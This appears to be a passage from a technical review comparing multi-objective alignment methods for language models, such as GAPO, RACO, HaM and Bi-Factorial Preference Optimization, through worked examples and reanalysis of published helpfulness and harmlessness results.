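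*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) overlooks this when it describes a point where no direction improves every objective as a balanced trade-off. Its method, PAMA, is related to MGDA but needs less computation because it compares advantages, which measure how much better an output is than expected, instead of gradients with billions of entries. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, and its formula then reduces to taking the smallest advantage. For example, advantages of 3 and 1 give 1, while 3 and −1 give 0. PAMA therefore reinforces only outputs that do better than expected on every objective. This prevents a gain on one objective from hiding a loss on another, but it doesn't direct more effort to the objective with the larger gap.

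### Correcting for gradient size and priorities

Another weakness of plain MGDA is that the shortest average favours objectives with small gradients. If harmlessness is almost at its maximum, its gradient is close to zero, so MGDA gives it nearly all the weight and helpfulness stalls. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length before computing the shared direction. In the two-parameter example, helpfulness then improves about 2.9 times as fast as harmlessness, which is the ratio of the gradients' lengths. A second version of GAPO divides by the square of the length.

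Dividing by length also has a useful side effect, which is that changing a reward's units no longer changes the update. Li and colleagues also argue that underdeveloped objectives have larger gradients, so they get more of the improvement. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a large gradient shows how fast a score can rise now rather than how far it can rise in total.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. They don't report gaps, but they include a model trained for each objective alone, so the gaps are easy to calculate.

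| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 0 | 24.82 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 16.73 | 0 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 4.50 | 11.22 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 2.18 | 7.11 |
| GAPO, length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 2.04 | 5.13 |
| GAPO, squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 6.24 |

Dividing by length keeps the largest gap smaller than any other method in the table does, unless a point of helpfulness counts for more than about three points of harmlessness. All four methods that combine the objectives still have a harmlessness gap more than twice their helpfulness gap. With equal weights, minimising the largest gap would have put more emphasis on improving harmlessness, even if helpfulness fell somewhat.

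*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by the objective's current loss to find the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient gets a large weight because it seems to be far from its optimum. This assumes that the lowest attainable loss is close to zero, which is false for DPO when judges disagree. If only 75% of judges prefer the better response in each pair, the loss starts at 0.69 and can't fall below about 0.56 unless the model memorises individual labels. Once the model has learned everything it can about this objective, the gradient is near zero but the loss is still about 0.56, so the method gives the objective nearly all the weight.

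Using the original gradients for the update also removes the guarantee that every objective improves. In the two-parameter example, each loss can be written as a constant minus the score. If the current losses are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, and the resulting step makes harmlessness worse.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. It doesn't rate harmlessness, so the results are only indirect evidence about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. On Gemma-2-2b-it, only their method significantly improved overall quality over the starting model, raising the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points. It beat an equally weighted sum by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on each objective. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, dividing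 by length did better than their method on three of the four objectives.

Plain MGDA also gives the developer no way to set priorities. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that it may stop at a point that doesn't reflect the trade-off a user wants. Their method, RACO, starts from a weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction of limited size, intended to help the objective doing worst in that step. It caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the weight the user gave that objective. Without the cap, an objective with a weight of 0.2 could dominate the correction.

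Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. If training always found the best such point, RACO would solve the same problem as a weighted sum, and on the example's scores it would pick A or C but never B. But a neural network's loss has many stationary points, some much better than others, and RACO can change which one training reaches.

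Chen and colleagues tested RACO on BeaverTails, which labels responses to risky prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained four models of about 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses, prioritising harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with two other methods, one of them a plain weighted sum. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful. These results support using RACO to train for a chosen set of weights, provided the developer can also tune the size of the correction, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.4 for some models and 0.7 or 0.8 for others.

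### Training several policies

A developer who doesn't know the right balance can train several policies and let someone else choose among them. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) do this in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Their method, HaM, trains the policies together to maximise their hypervolume. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area covered by a set of rectangles, one for each policy's pair of scores. Overlaps count once, so a policy with scores similar to another's adds little.

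Measured from (0, 0), the areas for A, B and C are 4,500, 4,624 and 4,500. If the team can keep only one model, it keeps B. If it can keep two, the choice changes:

| Models kept | Area covered |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5,724 |
| B and C | 5,724 |
| A and C | 6,500 |
| A, B and C | 6,824 |

The best pair leaves out B, the most balanced model, because A and C overlap less. A user who wanted a compromise would have to choose between two extremes. Keeping all three solves this, but the final choice still requires a rule or a judgement about priorities.

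HaM avoids storing several full models because its policies share every layer except the last, which turns the model's internal representation into next-token probabilities. Each policy's score on an objective is the average log-probability of the responses in a dataset, weighted by their rewards on that objective and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This score differs from the expected reward of the policy's own responses, but it is easier to compute.

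Mukherjee and colleagues used HaM to train five policies at a time and compared them with Rewards-in-Context and with models trained on weighted sums. On helpfulness and harmlessness, HaM's front dominated both alternatives with OPT-350m, but only the weighted-sum models with OPT-6.7B. When OPT-350m was trained further on its own responses, no method dominated another.

The fronts are hard to interpret because each point is one policy's average on one cluster of similar prompts. A policy can do very well on a cluster where the two goals hardly conflict, so its largest gap across all prompts could be much bigger than you would expect from its best points.

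Leaving the choice to users is also awkward when other people bear the harm, or when the user is at risk. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks which drugs to use for suicide. The more helpful policy lists some, while the other responds that it can't give medical advice. A developer would have to remove the first policy before offering anyone a choice, which amounts to setting a minimum level of harmlessness.

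### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying helpfulness by harmlessness is Nash's bargaining rule with a starting point of (0, 0). This selects B, as HaM does with a single policy. Unlike the largest-gap criterion, it needs no ideal point.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use a shifted product as the reward for a response:

$$g = (s + \bar{s})\,(h + 0.5).$$

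Here $s$ is the response's safety and $h$ is the probability that people find it more helpful than another of the model's responses. Both lie between 0 and 1. $\bar{s}$ is the average safety of the model's responses to the same prompt. The added constants keep a single zero from making the whole reward zero.

The constants also weaken the preference for balance. With the example's scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\bar{s}$ set to 0.5, A and C each come to 1.40 and B to about 1.39, so B ranks below both.

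Zhang and colleagues want to prefer safe responses in general and to reward helpfulness only among safe ones, but the product doesn't always do this. If $\bar{s}$ is 0.8, an unsafe response with the highest helpfulness gets a reward of $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, while a safe response with the lowest helpfulness gets $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The product also gives more helpful unsafe responses a higher reward than less helpful ones, although a detailed answer to a dangerous question is usually worse than a vague one.

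Training uses a label for each pair of responses instead of calculating the product directly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this leads to the same optimal policy. In the basic version, the label is 1.5 if only the more helpful response is safe, 1 if both are safe, 0 if neither is, and −0.5 if only the less helpful one is safe. A positive label raises the probability of the more helpful response relative to the other, and a negative label lowers it. The method needs to know only which response is more helpful and whether each response is safe.

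On Mistral, this method scored 13.33 for helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 77.16 for harmlessness on the paper's own benchmark. DPO on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data was more helpful (14.71) but far less harmless (49.03). DPO on safety data alone scored 76.66 for harmlessness but only 4.34 for helpfulness. A model trained by reinforcement learning on both rewards scored lower than this method on both helpfulness (10.83) and harmlessness (61.71). Compared with DPO on the mixture, this method gives up 1.4 points of helpfulness for 28 of harmlessness, which looks like a good trade, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

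### Comparing the published results

Nobody can rank these methods from the published figures, because each paper uses its own models, prompts and measures. Li and colleagues score responses with the same reward models that guided training, which favours any policy that has learned to exploit them. A different test can change the ranking. On prompts from HH-RLHF, another helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, GAPO's two versions had almost the same average reward (11.19 when dividing by length and 11.23 when dividing by its square). When GPT-4o judged responses to other prompts, the version that divides by length was clearly better.

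The papers don't report the largest gap, and a model trained for one objective doesn't always work as the benchmark for calculating it. On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues' helpfulness-only model scored 9.44 for helpfulness, while GAPO scored 12.87. With 9.44 as the benchmark, GAPO's gap would be negative. Zhang and colleagues' helpfulness-only model scored 10.99 on AlpacaEval, well below the 14.71 of the model trained on mixed data. In both cases, the highest score from any model is a safer benchmark.

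A direct test would train one model to minimise the largest gap and compare it with the alternatives on the same data. The closest method in these experiments is GroupDRO, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues used as a baseline. It gives more weight to objectives with high raw losses, without subtracting the best attainable loss. On Gemma-2-2b-it, GroupDRO had the best result for honesty but did worse than the equally weighted sum on the other three objectives.

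Most of the experiments use small research models, so they are also weak evidence of how commercial developers balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's work on Llama 2 as a precedent for combining separate helpfulness and safety rewards. Almost any of the rules above could combine two rewards, so this doesn't imply that Meta minimised the largest gap.
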